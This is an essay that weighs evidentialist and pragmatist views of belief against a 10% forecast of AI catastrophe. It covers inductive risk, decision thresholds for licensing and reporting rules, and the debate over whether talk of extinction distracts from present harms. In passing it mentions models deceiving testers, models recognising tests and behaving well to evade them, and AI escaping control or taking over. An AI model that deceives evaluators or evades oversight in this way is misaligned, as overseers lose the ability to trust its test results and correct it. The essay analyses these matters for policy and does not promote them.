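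William James, in *The Will to Believe* (1896), thought Clifford was too afraid of being fooled. Someone who never believes without sufficient evidence avoids many errors but misses some truths, and how to weigh the two is partly a matter of temperament. James compares Clifford to a general who tells his soldiers to stay out of battle forever rather than risk a wound.

*Prudential Arguments, Naturalized Epistemology, and the Will to Believe* notes that modern defenders of believing for the sake of benefits often claim James as an ancestor. But James allowed the will to decide only under strict conditions. Both alternatives must be live, meaning that the person could seriously believe either. The choice must be forced, meaning that the person can't avoid it. It must also be momentous, like the choice to join a polar expedition, and the evidence must be unable to settle it.

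The listener would struggle to meet these conditions. The danger from AI is a live possibility for many people, and it is certainly momentous. But nobody has to believe either that a catastrophe will come or that it won't, since a person with a credence of 0.1 believes neither. Parliament does face a forced choice about licensing, because delay leaves companies unlicensed, but that is a choice about what to do. There is also evidence about how dangerous AI is, even if there isn't enough of it. James excluded nearly all scientific questions because, he said, we are "recorders, not makers, of the truth" about nature.

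James made an exception for beliefs that help to make themselves true. A few robbers can loot a train full of brave passengers because each passenger expects to be shot before anyone joins him in resisting. If the passengers trusted one another to resist, nobody would try to rob a train. Executives at rival AI companies may be in a similar position if each would slow down only when the others did. James would let them have some faith in one another before the evidence was complete. But that would be faith that companies can cooperate, and it would help people who take the 10% seriously at least as much as people who don't.

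James also speaks of a right to believe "at our own risk", but the shipowner was risking other people's lives. Anyone who decided for a whole country that AI was safe would be doing the same.

### Why a bribe is the wrong kind of reason

Later evidentialists have looked for an argument that doesn't depend on harm. Many start with the example of a bribe. If someone offers you a million dollars to believe that the earth is flat, you may want the money badly, but the offer doesn't persuade you.

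Nishi Shah (2006), in *A New Argument for Evidentialism*, thinks that this reveals something about belief itself. If you wonder whether to believe that it is snowing, you look outside. The question of whether to believe it gives way at once to the question of whether it is true, a feature philosophers call transparency. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A consideration is a reason for you to believe something only if it could move you towards believing it when you deliberate about whether to.
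2. Only considerations that bear on whether it is true can move you in that way.
3. So only those considerations are reasons for belief.

The philosopher Richard Foley, a pragmatist, seems to accept the second step but would reject the first. On his view, our inability to believe for money is a limitation that sometimes stops us from believing what we have good reason to believe. Shah replies that pragmatists can't explain this limitation. They can't explain it by a desire for true beliefs, because even a husband who wants to think his wife faithful, whether or not she is, can't settle what to believe by asking what would save the marriage. They also can't say that only evidence causes beliefs, because wishful thinking is common. Shah's own explanation is that a belief, by definition, is correct only if it is true, so anyone who asks what to believe is already asking what is true.

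If he is right, the listener who asks whether to believe the 10% forecast must think about AI systems, and the fate of small software companies is irrelevant. The listener's dislike of licensing could still affect his answer, but only if he didn't acknowledge its influence. The argument's weak point is its definition of deliberation. *Belief Without Evidence* (2005) objects that the question of whether to believe a claim reduces to the question of whether it is true only if we artificially restrict what counts as deliberating about belief. A woman who wonders whether she would be happier if she were religious is, in an ordinary sense, considering whether to believe.

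Thomas Kelly (2002), in *The Rationality of Belief and Some Other Propositional Attitudes*, admits that people can often get the beliefs they want. If someone pays you to believe that the lights are on in your office, you can switch them on. Your belief will then be based on seeing the lights, although you would not have formed it without the money.

Kelly tests what a belief is based on by asking what would make the person give it up. He imagines an agnostic who calculates that she would be better off believing in God, so she takes up religious rituals and avoids unbelievers until she believes. Then a despot who persecutes believers seizes power. Believing no longer benefits her, but she goes on believing, so her belief was never based on the benefits, which were her reason for taking up the rituals.

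The listener could likewise stop reading alarming reports and spend his evenings with optimists until he sincerely put the chance of catastrophe at 1%. If he later learned that licensing would be cheap, he probably wouldn't change his estimate. His fear of licensing explains why he sought out optimists, but it isn't evidence that the chance is 1%.

Kelly also describes a way to steer one's beliefs without breaking any rule of evidence. Someone can keep investigating while the evidence is unwelcome and stop once it is welcome. Her beliefs will all fit the evidence she has, but more of them will be ones she wanted. An AI company that ordered new tests after every alarming result and stopped at the first reassuring one would accumulate a reassuring set of reports. A charity worried about AI could accumulate an alarming set by doing the opposite. So we need to know why people stopped looking,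 as well as what they found.

None of this explains what is wrong with the bribe as a reason. Pamela Hieronymi (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Reason*, gives the example of a murder in which the butler is a suspect. His desire for revenge is a reason to believe him guilty. Suppose also that a mob will kill you unless you testify convincingly against him, and you are a terrible liar. Believing him guilty would save your life, which also counts in favour of believing it. Derek Parfit called the first kind of reason object-given, because it comes from what the belief is about, and the second state-given, because it comes from the state of having the belief. Hieronymi thinks that such labels don't explain why only the butler's motive seems to be a proper reason. If a reason is anything that counts in favour of an attitude, the mob's threat is a reason too.

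She proposes instead that a reason is a consideration that bears on a question. According to Gabriele Gava's lecture slides, *Hieronymi, The wrong kind of reason*, she holds that the proper reasons for an attitude bear on a question that you can't settle without having the attitude. Once you have settled whether the butler committed the murder, you have a belief about it. But you could settle whether it would be *useful* to believe him guilty and still have no idea who the murderer was. In the same way, the listener could become certain that believing the 10% forecast would be harmful without having any view about AI.

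### The pragmatists' reply

Pragmatists answer that evidentialists assume what they need to prove. Stephanie Leary's *In Defense of Practical Reasons for Belief* (2017) argues that even if a belief is correct only when it is true, evidentialists still have to show why nothing else can be a reason for having it. Similarly, a chess move is good if it helps you win, but a father playing his young daughter may have an excellent reason to make a bad move.

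Susanna Rinard thinks we should decide what to believe the same way we decide what to do. Some object that nobody can believe something for the sake of its benefits. Rinard is willing to concede that we can't believe without evidence, but says that evidence can help to produce a belief without being the reason we hold it. A pragmatist could say that money is the reason the person who switched on the office lights believes they are on, and that seeing them was only the means. Kelly's despot is less of a problem on this view, because a belief can outlast a benefit and still have been formed for it, just as someone who bought a house for its garden still owns the house, and still bought it for that reason, after the garden dies.

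Berker's combinatorial argument raises a different difficulty. We should suspend judgement when the evidence for and against a claim is evenly balanced, but we may choose either of two actions when the practical reasons for them are evenly balanced. If both kinds of reason bore on belief, some rule would have to combine them into a single verdict, and Berker argues that no plausible rule does. Pragmatists can reply that people combine very different considerations whenever they make a hard decision, but they still need to explain how evidence and practical reasons combine in the case of belief.

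Even if the pragmatists are right, their view doesn't help the listener much, because he still has to show that believing the forecast would do more harm than good. Belief might lead to licensing, but whether licensing would be harmful on balance depends partly on how likely a catastrophe is. If licensing does 2 units of harm and halves the chance of a 100-unit loss, as Anna supposed, it does more good than harm whenever the chance of catastrophe is above 4%. So the listener needs evidence of how likely a catastrophe is before he can decide that people would be better off not believing in the danger. If his evidence points to 10%, then on these figures a belief that kept licensing out would do more harm than one that brought it in.

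The harm he fears would also come from millions of people, or a majority in parliament, believing the forecast. One citizen's credence has almost no effect on whether a law passes, so the harm gives each citizen almost no practical reason to change theirs. A legislator with the deciding vote has more influence, but she can believe the 10% forecast and still avoid the whole harm by voting against licensing. The cancer patient couldn't get the benefit without the belief, because the optimism itself was supposed to help him.

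### Giving up one truth to gain others

The listener might instead appeal to knowledge. Ng worried that alarm was putting students off AI. If fewer students enter the field, we will learn less about how AI works, including how to make it safe. Perhaps researchers should disbelieve the 10% figure for the sake of the true beliefs that a larger field would produce.

Berker (2013), in *Epistemic Teleology and the Separateness of Propositions*, opposes theories that derive what we ought to believe from the value of states such as having true beliefs, because such theories lead to implausible trade-offs. A stock example is an atheist scientist who can win a grant from a religious foundation only if he genuinely comes to believe in God. The grant would let him discover thousands of truths. If the aim is to have as many true beliefs and as few false ones as possible, he ought to believe in God, even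 though the grant has no bearing on whether God exists. The word "separateness" in the title echoes a common objection in ethics, that adding up everyone's welfare can justify sacrificing one person to benefit others.

The students are like the grant. So is the money that a safety institute might attract for valuable studies by announcing a frightening 30%.

Berker's objection works against people who think that the overall growth of knowledge can justify a particular belief, but who find it absurd to conclude that the scientist should believe in God. It has less force against a pragmatist who accepts that conclusion.

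### When higher stakes call for more evidence

Some philosophers think practical considerations can only change how much justification a belief requires, which is the smaller role Fogal described. This view is called pragmatic encroachment.

Jason Stanley discusses a well-known example in *Knowledge and Practical Interests* (2005). Hannah and Sarah drive past their bank on a Friday afternoon, meaning to deposit their pay, and see long queues. Hannah remembers that the bank was open on a Saturday two weeks ago. If little depends on the deposit, she seems to know that the bank will be open tomorrow and that she can come back then. If they will miss an important payment unless the money is in by Saturday, she seems not to know this, although her evidence is the same. Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath defend the related principle that you are justified in believing something only if your evidence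 is good enough for you to act as though it were true.

In the case of AI, this is a bigger problem for people who dismiss the danger than for the forecaster. She doesn't believe that a catastrophe is coming, so high stakes can't undermine that belief. The listener, however, may want to believe outright that there will be no catastrophe. With licensing at 2 units, he can act as though that were true only if he puts the chance of catastrophe below 4%. If he accepts the forecaster's 10%, he is only 90% confident that there will be no catastrophe, when he would need to be more than 96% confident.

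If he thinks licensing would cost 8 units, it would be worth having only if the danger is above 16%, so he could ignore a 10% danger when deciding about licences. But suppose a rule requiring companies to report accidents would cost a tenth of a unit and remove a twentieth of the danger. That rule would be worth having above 2%, so he could not ignore a 10% danger when deciding about it. The high cost of licensing therefore doesn't entitle him to a general belief that AI is safe.

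Confident pessimists also face a higher standard. Someone who is 95% sure of a catastrophe might give up her career, or support emergency powers that would be disastrous if she were wrong. She may need to be even surer before she treats the matter as settled.

Defenders of moral encroachment extend the idea to harms that a belief might do to others. In an example they often use, the historian John Hope Franklin was hosting a dinner at a Washington club where most of the other Black people present were staff. A white woman took him for an attendant and told him to fetch her coat. Rima Basu argues that a belief like hers can itself wrong someone, even when the odds seem to favour it. Renée Jorgensen Bolinger emphasises the risk of mistakes that repeatedly fall on the same people. James Fritz argues that if practical stakes can raise the amount of evidence we need, moral stakes can too.

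Fritz also separates a moderate version of the view from a radical one. The moderate version considers how morally bad it would be to act on the belief if it is false, so this reason for not believing is clearly connected to how likely the belief is to be false. On the radical version, the belief can be bad to hold whether or not it is false, and he thinks this kind of reason is hard to distinguish from a bribe.

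The listener's complaint could be of either kind. If he says that licensing would needlessly ruin small developers if AI turned out to be safe, he is describing harm from a mistake, and he may fairly ask for better evidence. But on the moderate view, the lives lost if people mistakenly conclude that AI is safe also count, so he can't ask for better evidence of danger without also asking for better evidence of safety. If he says that people shouldn't believe in the danger because licensing would be bad even if the danger were real, the harm he describes has nothing to do with the chance of error.

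Georgi Gardiner, in *Evidentialism and Moral Encroachment* (2018), doubts that we need to say morality raises the standard of evidence. She thinks that when beliefs like the club guest's are morally faulty, the person has usually handled the evidence badly as well. The guest had evidence about most of the Black people in the room and very little about Franklin, so we can criticise the guest for jumping to a conclusion without appealing to a higher standard. On Gardiner's approach, someone who feels sure that AI will be harmless because most feared technologies were harmless should look harder at AI itself, even if nobody's life depended on it.

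### What happens to a credence

On the usual version of encroachment, Hannah is equally confident that the bank will be open whether or not the payment matters. High stakes affect only whether that confidence is enough for outright belief. The listener therefore can't use them to argue for lowering a credence in catastrophe from 0.1 to 0.01.

Sarah Moss goes further, holding that credences can count as knowledge and that moral stakes can affect whether they do. If your evidence is whatever you know, and what you know depends on the stakes, then high stakes can also deprive you of evidence and so change how probable things are for you. But this needn't make AI look safer. Suppose a reassuring test result was half as likely if AI is dangerous as if it is safe, and it lowered your credence in catastrophe from 10% to about 5%. If the stakes are so high that you no longer count as knowing the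 test was sound, you should go back to 10%.

A person can also believe outright that the chance is 10% and treat that figure as settled when she makes plans. High stakes might well make this unjustified, given how much forecasters disagree, but treating 1% as settled would then be equally unjustified. She would have to spread her confidence over a range of figures and plan with all of them in mind.

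### Telling other people

James's essay explains why so few scientists even look at the evidence for telepathy by citing a remark a leading biologist once made to him. The biologist said that even if telepathy were real, scientists should band together to keep it "suppressed and concealed", because it would upset the assumptions they needed for their work. This was a practical reason, of a sort, to hide telepathy whether or not it was real, but it could not have justified saying that telepathy doesn't exist.

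Even if the pragmatists are right about belief and the harm is as great as the listener fears, the harm gives him only a practical reason to believe that the chance of catastrophe is 1%. If a legislator asks him whether the 10% is right, she will assume that his answer rests on evidence about AI, and the benefits of his believing 1% are not such evidence. Similarly, the cancer patient may have a good practical reason to expect to recover, but that gives his pathologist no reason to report that the tumour is benign.

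The listener could argue that calling the forecast false would do good in itself, by preventing licensing. That is an argument for deceiving people, and it needs the same kind of defence as any other serious deception, including an account of what happens if the danger is real and people have stopped preparing for it. He may not feel that he is deceiving anyone if he has first talked himself into believing the 1% figure, just as Clifford's shipowner could have sincerely told the emigrants that the ship was sound.

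## How much evidence a costly policy requires

We should want stronger evidence before adopting a policy that would do harm. Richard Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that the same is true of accepting a scientific hypothesis. Evidence never proves a hypothesis, so scientists must decide whether the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. We should be very sure that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison before we sell it, but we can accept that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective on much weaker evidence. Philosophers call the risk of harm from wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

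Rudner wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's physicists had to be, before they set off the first atomic bomb, that it wouldn't start an unstoppable chain reaction. Heather Douglas (2007), in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, says that Hans Bethe examined whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere and found the chance vanishingly small. AI companies now make similar decisions. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several of them added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Because the possible harm was so serious, the companies didn't wait until they had shown that the models were dangerous.

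### Whether scientists should only report probabilities

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, drew a different lesson from such examples. A doctor and a vet both want to know whether a batch of polio vaccine is free of active virus, the doctor before giving it to a child and the vet before giving it to a pet monkey. The vet can reasonably use a batch that the doctor should refuse, so a scientist who declares the batch safe or unsafe will give one of them the wrong advice. Jeffrey thought she should tell both of them how probable it is that the batch is safe and let each decide. The forecaster does this when she says 10%. A parliament considering licences and a graduate choosing a career can both use her figure, even if they need different degrees of confidence before they act.

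Rudner had anticipated this answer. He said that a scientist who reports a probability of 10% is accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 10%, and that accepting any hypothesis requires judging how bad a mistake would be. Douglas wrote that, as far as she knew, Rudner's critics had never addressed this argument, but Jeffrey did in his last paragraph. He replied that scientists should not accept any hypotheses, including those about probabilities, but he admitted that the difficulty was weighty and might be fatal to his view.

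Jeffrey is right that the forecaster can be 10% confident without having accepted any hypothesis about her own confidence. But to publish a figure, she has to decide when to stop investigating and whether to give one number or a range.

The forecaster also relies on evidence that other people have already interpreted. Douglas describes a 1978 study in which researchers fed rats dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product, and looked for tumours in their livers. Over the next fourteen years, three other groups examined the same slides of the livers and reached different conclusions about how many rats had cancer. Calling a doubtful patch of tissue a tumour could lead to unnecessary regulation, while calling it healthy could leave people exposed to a poison. AI researchers face much the same choice when they decide whether a model's odd answer in a test counts as deception. Somebody has already made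 dozens of these decisions before the forecaster reads that a model deceived its testers in 3% of trials.

Douglas thinks values have a legitimate but limited role throughout scientific work. They can help determine how much evidence to ask for and which mistakes to avoid most carefully, but they can't replace evidence. *Science and Values* also reports her view that as evidence accumulates and uncertainty shrinks, values have less influence on what to accept.

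Someone could follow this rule and still get whatever answer they wanted by saying "not enough" each time new evidence arrived. *Douglas on values* (2013) finds Douglas's distinction between the permitted and forbidden roles of values ambiguous, with weaknesses on either reading. In practice, it helps to make people say beforehand how much evidence would satisfy them.

### What to say in public

Hicks (2014) thought that perhaps most specialists had come to accept a substantial role for ethical and political values in science, though he cited a 2013 paper by Gregor Betz as a sign that the argument wasn't over. Betz defended value-free reporting because he thought scientists could hedge their claims until nobody could reasonably doubt them. A scientist might say that present tests can't rule out that a model is dangerous, instead of saying that it is dangerous. She might also give a wide range,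 or say what would follow if certain assumptions held. She would then need no more of a value judgement than people make when they accept that the earth is round.

Scientists who hedge enough to satisfy everyone can end up telling a minister almost nothing, such as that the chance of catastrophe is between 0 and 60%. They must also choose among hedged claims. "Tests can't rule out that this model is dangerous" and "no test has shown that this model is dangerous" may both be beyond dispute, but they would lead to very different headlines. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, defends Rudner's conclusion for scientists who advise governments, partly by considering the form in which they have to report. If a ministry wants every risk rated low, medium or high, an adviser whose credence is 10% can hardly choose a rating without thinking about what the ministry will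 do next.

Stephen John has argued that public statements need a fixed, high standard of evidence because the public contains people with very different values. If a forecaster lowers her standard because she dreads a catastrophe, people who dread regulation more have no reason to rely on what she says. Everyone can rely on a claim that meets a high standard. When she advises a single client, she can adjust the standard to that client's values.

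A high standard of evidence for public claims can also exclude serious dangers. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change left possible rapid changes in ice-sheet flow out of its projected range for sea-level rise, because scientists didn't yet understand them well enough. The panel said so clearly, but anyone who saw only the range would have missed that danger. Such a standard would similarly allow researchers to say that models sometimes recognise when they are being tested, but probably not that the chance of catastrophe is 10%. A forecaster could still offer the 10% as her own judgement if she didn't present it as an established result.

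### Acting on a claim without believing it

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen distinguished belief from acceptance. To believe something, in his sense, is to be disposed to feel that it is true. To accept it is to adopt a policy of using it as a premise when deciding what to do or think. We can choose what we accept but mostly not what we believe. An engineer designing a bridge may accept that a queue of fully loaded lorries will one day stretch from end to end, although she thinks this very unlikely, because she wants the bridge to stand if it happens.

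People can also accept a claim for one purpose and not for another. The members of a parliament might put the chance that an AI system will escape its developers' control at 2%. Without changing that estimate, they could accept that the system will escape when they write an emergency plan, and decline to accept it when they set the national budget. Similarly, the listener can keep his credence at 10% and still refuse to treat the danger as a good enough basis for licensing. He then has to explain why 10% is too low for licensing, which requires some arithmetic.

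### The threshold

Take a policy that costs 1 unit and would avert a loss of 20 units if a catastrophe is otherwise coming. (In the earlier formula, this 20 is *r × L*, the part of the loss that the policy would remove.) If we adopt the policy and there was no danger, we have wasted 1 unit. If we reject it and the danger was real, we have lost 20 units to save 1, so the mistake costs us 19. With *p* as the chance of catastrophe, adopting the policy is better on average when

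*p × 19 > (1 − p) × 1*, which simplifies to *p × 20 > 1*

So we should act if *p* is above 5%. More generally, if *B* is the loss averted and *C* is the cost, we should act when

*p × B > C*, or *p > C / B*

At a credence of 10%, the expected benefit is 0.10 × 20 = 2 units, twice the cost. As in Rudner's example of the drug and the belt buckles, the worse it would be to miss the danger, compared with acting on a false alarm, the less sure of it we need to be. Jeffrey gives an extreme case from Plato, in which Socrates thought people should keep looking for knowledge even if they doubted that they could find it. Jeffrey suggests values, "for amusement", that make the search worthwhile even at a probability of 0.001.

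If the listener lowers his credence from 10% to 4% because the policy is expensive, the expected benefit falls to 0.04 × 20 = 0.8 units and he rejects the policy. This is the double counting described earlier, since the formula already includes the expense as a cost of 1 unit. If he always cuts his credence in this proportion, he will reject the policy unless the evidence supports a credence above 12.5%, although the costs and benefits he accepts imply a threshold of 5%.

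A scientific adviser and a minister can both allow for a policy's cost without realising that the other has done so. Suppose the adviser thinks the chance is 10% but tells the minister 4%, because she doesn't want to frighten the government into an expensive law. The minister takes 4% as her honest estimate, compares it with a threshold of 5% that already reflects the law's cost, and turns the law down. The opposite error occurs when an adviser reports 20% to be on the safe side and the minister then adds his own safety margin. This is a strong practical argument for Jeffrey's division of labour, even if Rudner was right that no report is entirely free of values. Whoever decides on the policy should allow for its cost, and needs to know that nobody else has already done so.

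### How to oppose the policy at 10%

An opponent of the policy can dispute its cost or its effectiveness without changing his credence in catastrophe:

| | Cost | Loss averted | Threshold | At a credence of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 1 | 20 | 5% | Adopt |
| Policy works only half the time | 1 | 10 | 10% | Break even |
| Policy is hard to repeal and does harm for decades | 3 | 20 | 15% | Reject |

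A licensing law can be hard to repeal because companies that already hold licences want to keep their protection from new competitors. An opponent who mainly worries about this might accept a law that expires after three years unless parliament renews it. But if he gives extra weight to the law's harms because they are hard to undo, he must do the same for the risk of human extinction, which could not be undone at all.

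He can also argue for waiting. Suppose a year-long study has an 80% chance of an alarming result if the danger is real and a 20% chance if it isn't. An alarming result would raise a 10% credence to about 31%, and a reassuring one would lower it to about 3%. Parliament would then adopt the policy only after an alarming result. The policy's expected benefit would be 0.1 × 0.8 × 20 = 1.6 units, and since the chance of an alarming result is 26%, its expected cost would be 0.26. Waiting would therefore have an expected net gain of 1.34 units, compared with 1 unit for acting immediately and zero for never acting.

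This assumes that the policy works equally well a year later. If the delay would reduce the policy's protection by more than about a fifth, parliament should act now. The study also has to be good enough to change the decision. Suppose dangerous models often recognise the tests and behave well, so that the chance of an alarming result when the danger is real falls to 40%. A reassuring result would then lower the credence only to about 8%, still above the threshold. Parliament would adopt the policy whatever the study found, so it would have no reason to wait. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use.

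Asking for more evidence can be reasonable even when the estimated risk is already above the threshold for adopting a policy. One forecaster might say 10% after carefully studying the systems, and another might say 10% because she has no idea. If parliament has to decide today and has nothing else to go on, the two estimates support the same decision. But the second is much more likely to change with further research, so that research is more worthwhile.

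### Whether the probabilities are good enough to use

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, object to putting a number on *p* at all. They accept that governments can use probabilities for asteroids, because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics well enough to calculate how often large ones happen. Nobody has observed anything comparable to extinction by AI or has a theory from which to calculate its probability, so estimates rest on personal judgement and vary widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the middle half of AI experts' estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median estimate from experienced forecasters with good records on other questions was 0.38%.

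Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters' good records don't help much in judging their estimates of very unlikely events. They imagine a forecaster who is perfect except that she never gives any event a probability below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take roughly a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that she was worse than a forecaster without this fault. They also think AI researchers probably overestimate the danger, since people who expect AI to change the world are more likely to go into the field.

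Narayanan and Kapoor also argue on political grounds that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification that doesn't rely on controversial beliefs reasonable people can reject. They therefore put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, and set aside the possibility that forecasters underestimate the risk. This is a serious argument about when governments may use force. Like other value judgements, it can raise the standard that a restrictive law has to meet, but it isn't a reason to think that AI is safe.

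It also doesn't remove the need to judge how large the danger is. A parliament that rejects the policy in the example because of its cost is acting as if *p* were below 5%, even if nobody has mentioned a number. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. A commenter on the essay asked how they could know this if the forecasts were so unreliable. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply from an employee of the forecasting platform Metaculus, adds that stating probabilities lets people track whose predictions about AI progress turn out right.

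Even a very wide range of estimates can settle a decision when the policy costs little compared with the loss it could avert. Suppose we use 0.25% to 12%, although the tournament asked only about extinction, and not about what would happen without new controls. At a threshold of 5%, some of these experts would favour the policy and others would oppose it, so Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the numbers can't settle the matter. But a rule requiring companies to report accidents might cost 0.02 units and avert a loss of 10, which gives a threshold of 0.2%. Everyone in the range would support that rule, and so would the median experienced forecaster.

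Narayanan and Kapoor similarly want policies that would do some good even if the risk were negligible. In a later essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect AI to change society over decades, because organisations are slow to adopt new methods even after the technology exists. That would give people time to notice problems and respond. They therefore prefer resilience, the ability to limit damage and recover from it, to attempts to restrict who can build powerful models. They think such restrictions would concentrate power and leave fewer people working on defences.

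Many of the recommended resilience measures are worth taking even if the claims about AI risk are wrong. Hospitals with working backups and companies that repair their software quickly are better protected against ordinary criminals too. If such benefits cover a measure's cost, it passes the test at any credence in AI risk. The Bloomberg editorial that The Korea Times carried recommends that the US government get defensive technology to as many legitimate users as possible, which someone who thinks extinction is a fantasy could support. Resilience could also raise the credence needed to justify licensing. If it halved the loss that licensing could avert, from 20 units to 10, that threshold would rise from 5% to 10%.

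But resilience works best against disasters that leave people able to recover and learn. It would do much less against a system that quickly took control and couldn't be removed. Narayanan and Kapoor think such a takeover is very unlikely, largely because they expect AI to spread slowly and people to have many ways of controlling it. Someone who doubts those premises can support all their measures and still think them insufficient. So the case for relying on resilience alone also depends on how likely a sudden catastrophe is.

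### Acting early or waiting

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which makes no policy recommendations, describes an "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks arrives slowly and is hard to interpret. Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive evidence. The report itself shows how slowly evidence reaches legislators. It came out in February 2026 and drew on work published before December 2025, so it doesn't cover the attack on Hugging Face.

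*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, accepts that precautions based on limited evidence are more likely to backfire, but says that waiting for conclusive evidence isn't viable when the harm could be severe. It proposes addressing some risks now and deferring others until there is more evidence about the capabilities that would make them possible. This relies on researchers seeing the deferred risks coming in time, which the paper expects only if safety research speeds up as well.

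Many politicians and researchers put more weight on the danger of acting too early. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024, he said that regulation had to rest on empirical evidence. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues wrote the same year that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal policy". The threshold formula partly supports them, because a policy that is expensive and hard to reverse requires a higher credence unless it would also avert a correspondingly larger loss.

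*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) replies that governments that simply wait for evidence may never get it. In the earlier example, parliament is waiting for a study that nobody has commissioned. AI companies hold much of the evidence and have reasons not to collect or publish it. Lawyers commonly warn companies that an engineer's email about a design fault could be used against them in court, so a company may be safer if nobody writes the fault down.

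Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. For food, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring nutrition facts on the label is process regulation. They accept that limited understanding can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but they think it is a reason to introduce process rules immediately, because these would supply the missing evidence. They propose fifteen such rules, including registration of the most advanced models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

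One argument for registration is that its downside is practically negligible, since at worst some companies do unnecessary paperwork. That is plausible, but an outside assessment of a large model requires skilled people and access to commercial secrets, so mandating one should take stronger evidence. Anyone who proposes such rules should estimate the burden of each rule separately.

The listener may also fear that reporting rules would be the first step towards licensing. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if legislators found the reports persuasive. That answer may be too trusting, since officials who collect reports may want more powers whatever the reports contain. To guard against this, the listener could ask for a law that states in advance which findings would bring in licences, and that ends the reporting rules after five years if there are none. He and the forecaster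 could agree on which findings should count while still disagreeing about how likely they were. They would have to choose tests that models couldn't easily recognise as tests, or five years without such findings would be very weak evidence that the risk was low.

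## Objections to voicing AI risk claims

Someone can accept the forecaster's 10%, agree with her about how much evidence licensing would need, and still wish she would stop talking about the risk. Many remarks that sound like denials of AI risk are complaints about the effects of discussing it, and people often make both points together. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, quote the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who told El País that the idea of AI destroying humanity was "very unlikely and speculative" and that focusing on it took attention away from more important things. Her claim about AI could be right even if her claim about attention were wrong, and vice versa. The UK House of Lords has also made both points, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, calling fears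 for human existence exaggerated and saying they must not distract policymakers from nearer problems such as cyber attacks and disinformation.

### The distraction argument

In May 2023, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Nature's editors responded with an editorial headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to Swoboda and colleagues' summary, the editors argued that talk of doomsday encourages nations to race each other, which attracts investment and weakens calls for regulation, and that it lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion.

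The AI researcher Timnit Gebru called talk of extinction a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI companies. That is a charge about motives and needs separate treatment. The philosopher David Thorstad wrote that political leaders can use a distant catastrophe to distract from their failure to deal with harms AI already causes. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023) pointed out that experts had been warning about those harms for many years.

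In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues explain how the distraction is supposed to work. Governments pass only so many laws a year, and researchers' time and funders' money are limited. People also take cues from one another about what deserves attention, so a whole profession can end up focusing on the same thing. Rules written with a future superintelligence in mind may also get in the way of other aims. For example, restricting the open release of AI models might stop a dangerous system from spreading, but it could also make it harder for outsiders to examine models or compete with the largest companies. Richards and colleagues don't want research on extinction to stop, but they object to ranking extinction from AI with nuclear war and pandemics, partly because they think it very unlikely. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives*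 (2025) similarly accepts that long-term risks matter but objects to the outsized attention that artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most intellectual tasks as well as people) receives.

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument like this:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI, which mostly means the risk of human extinction, increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, lets companies turn public discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems.
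2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harm that AI does today.
3. So it distracts from the harm that AI does today.

This argument is about the effects of voicing AI risk claims, and it doesn't bear on how likely a catastrophe is. Those effects can occur whether or not the claims are true, just as a fire alarm interrupts a lesson whether or not there is a fire.

For each of the four effects, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it has happened, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. Their answers are roughly these:

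| Claimed effect | Has it happened? | Did talk of extinction cause it? | Would it distract? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hype and investment | Yes. Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion | No evidence. ChatGPT probably caused both the investment and the worry | Not necessarily. The money could help with both problems |
| Executives dominate policy debates | Partly. Many academics and campaigners take part too | Probably not. They already had money and power | It could, if they resist regulation |
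| Companies turn discussion to future risks | Limited evidence | Little sign of it | Somewhat, if they play down present harms |
| Politicians legislate for future systems | Mostly not | The evidence points the other way | In principle |

They also reject the second premise as it stands, because attention to one danger can increase attention to others. They acknowledge some trade-offs. For example, someone worried about bias may want developers to clean their training data, while someone worried about extinction may think this would achieve little. Overall, they find the argument largely unsupported.

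One of the seven co-authors, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published an open letter in 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. His affiliation is a reason to check the evaluation, and some parts of it are better than others. The point about ChatGPT is convincing, since a popular product is a more obvious reason to invest than a warning about it. The comparison with tobacco and energy companies is also useful, because executives in those industries dominated policy debates while downplaying the risks.

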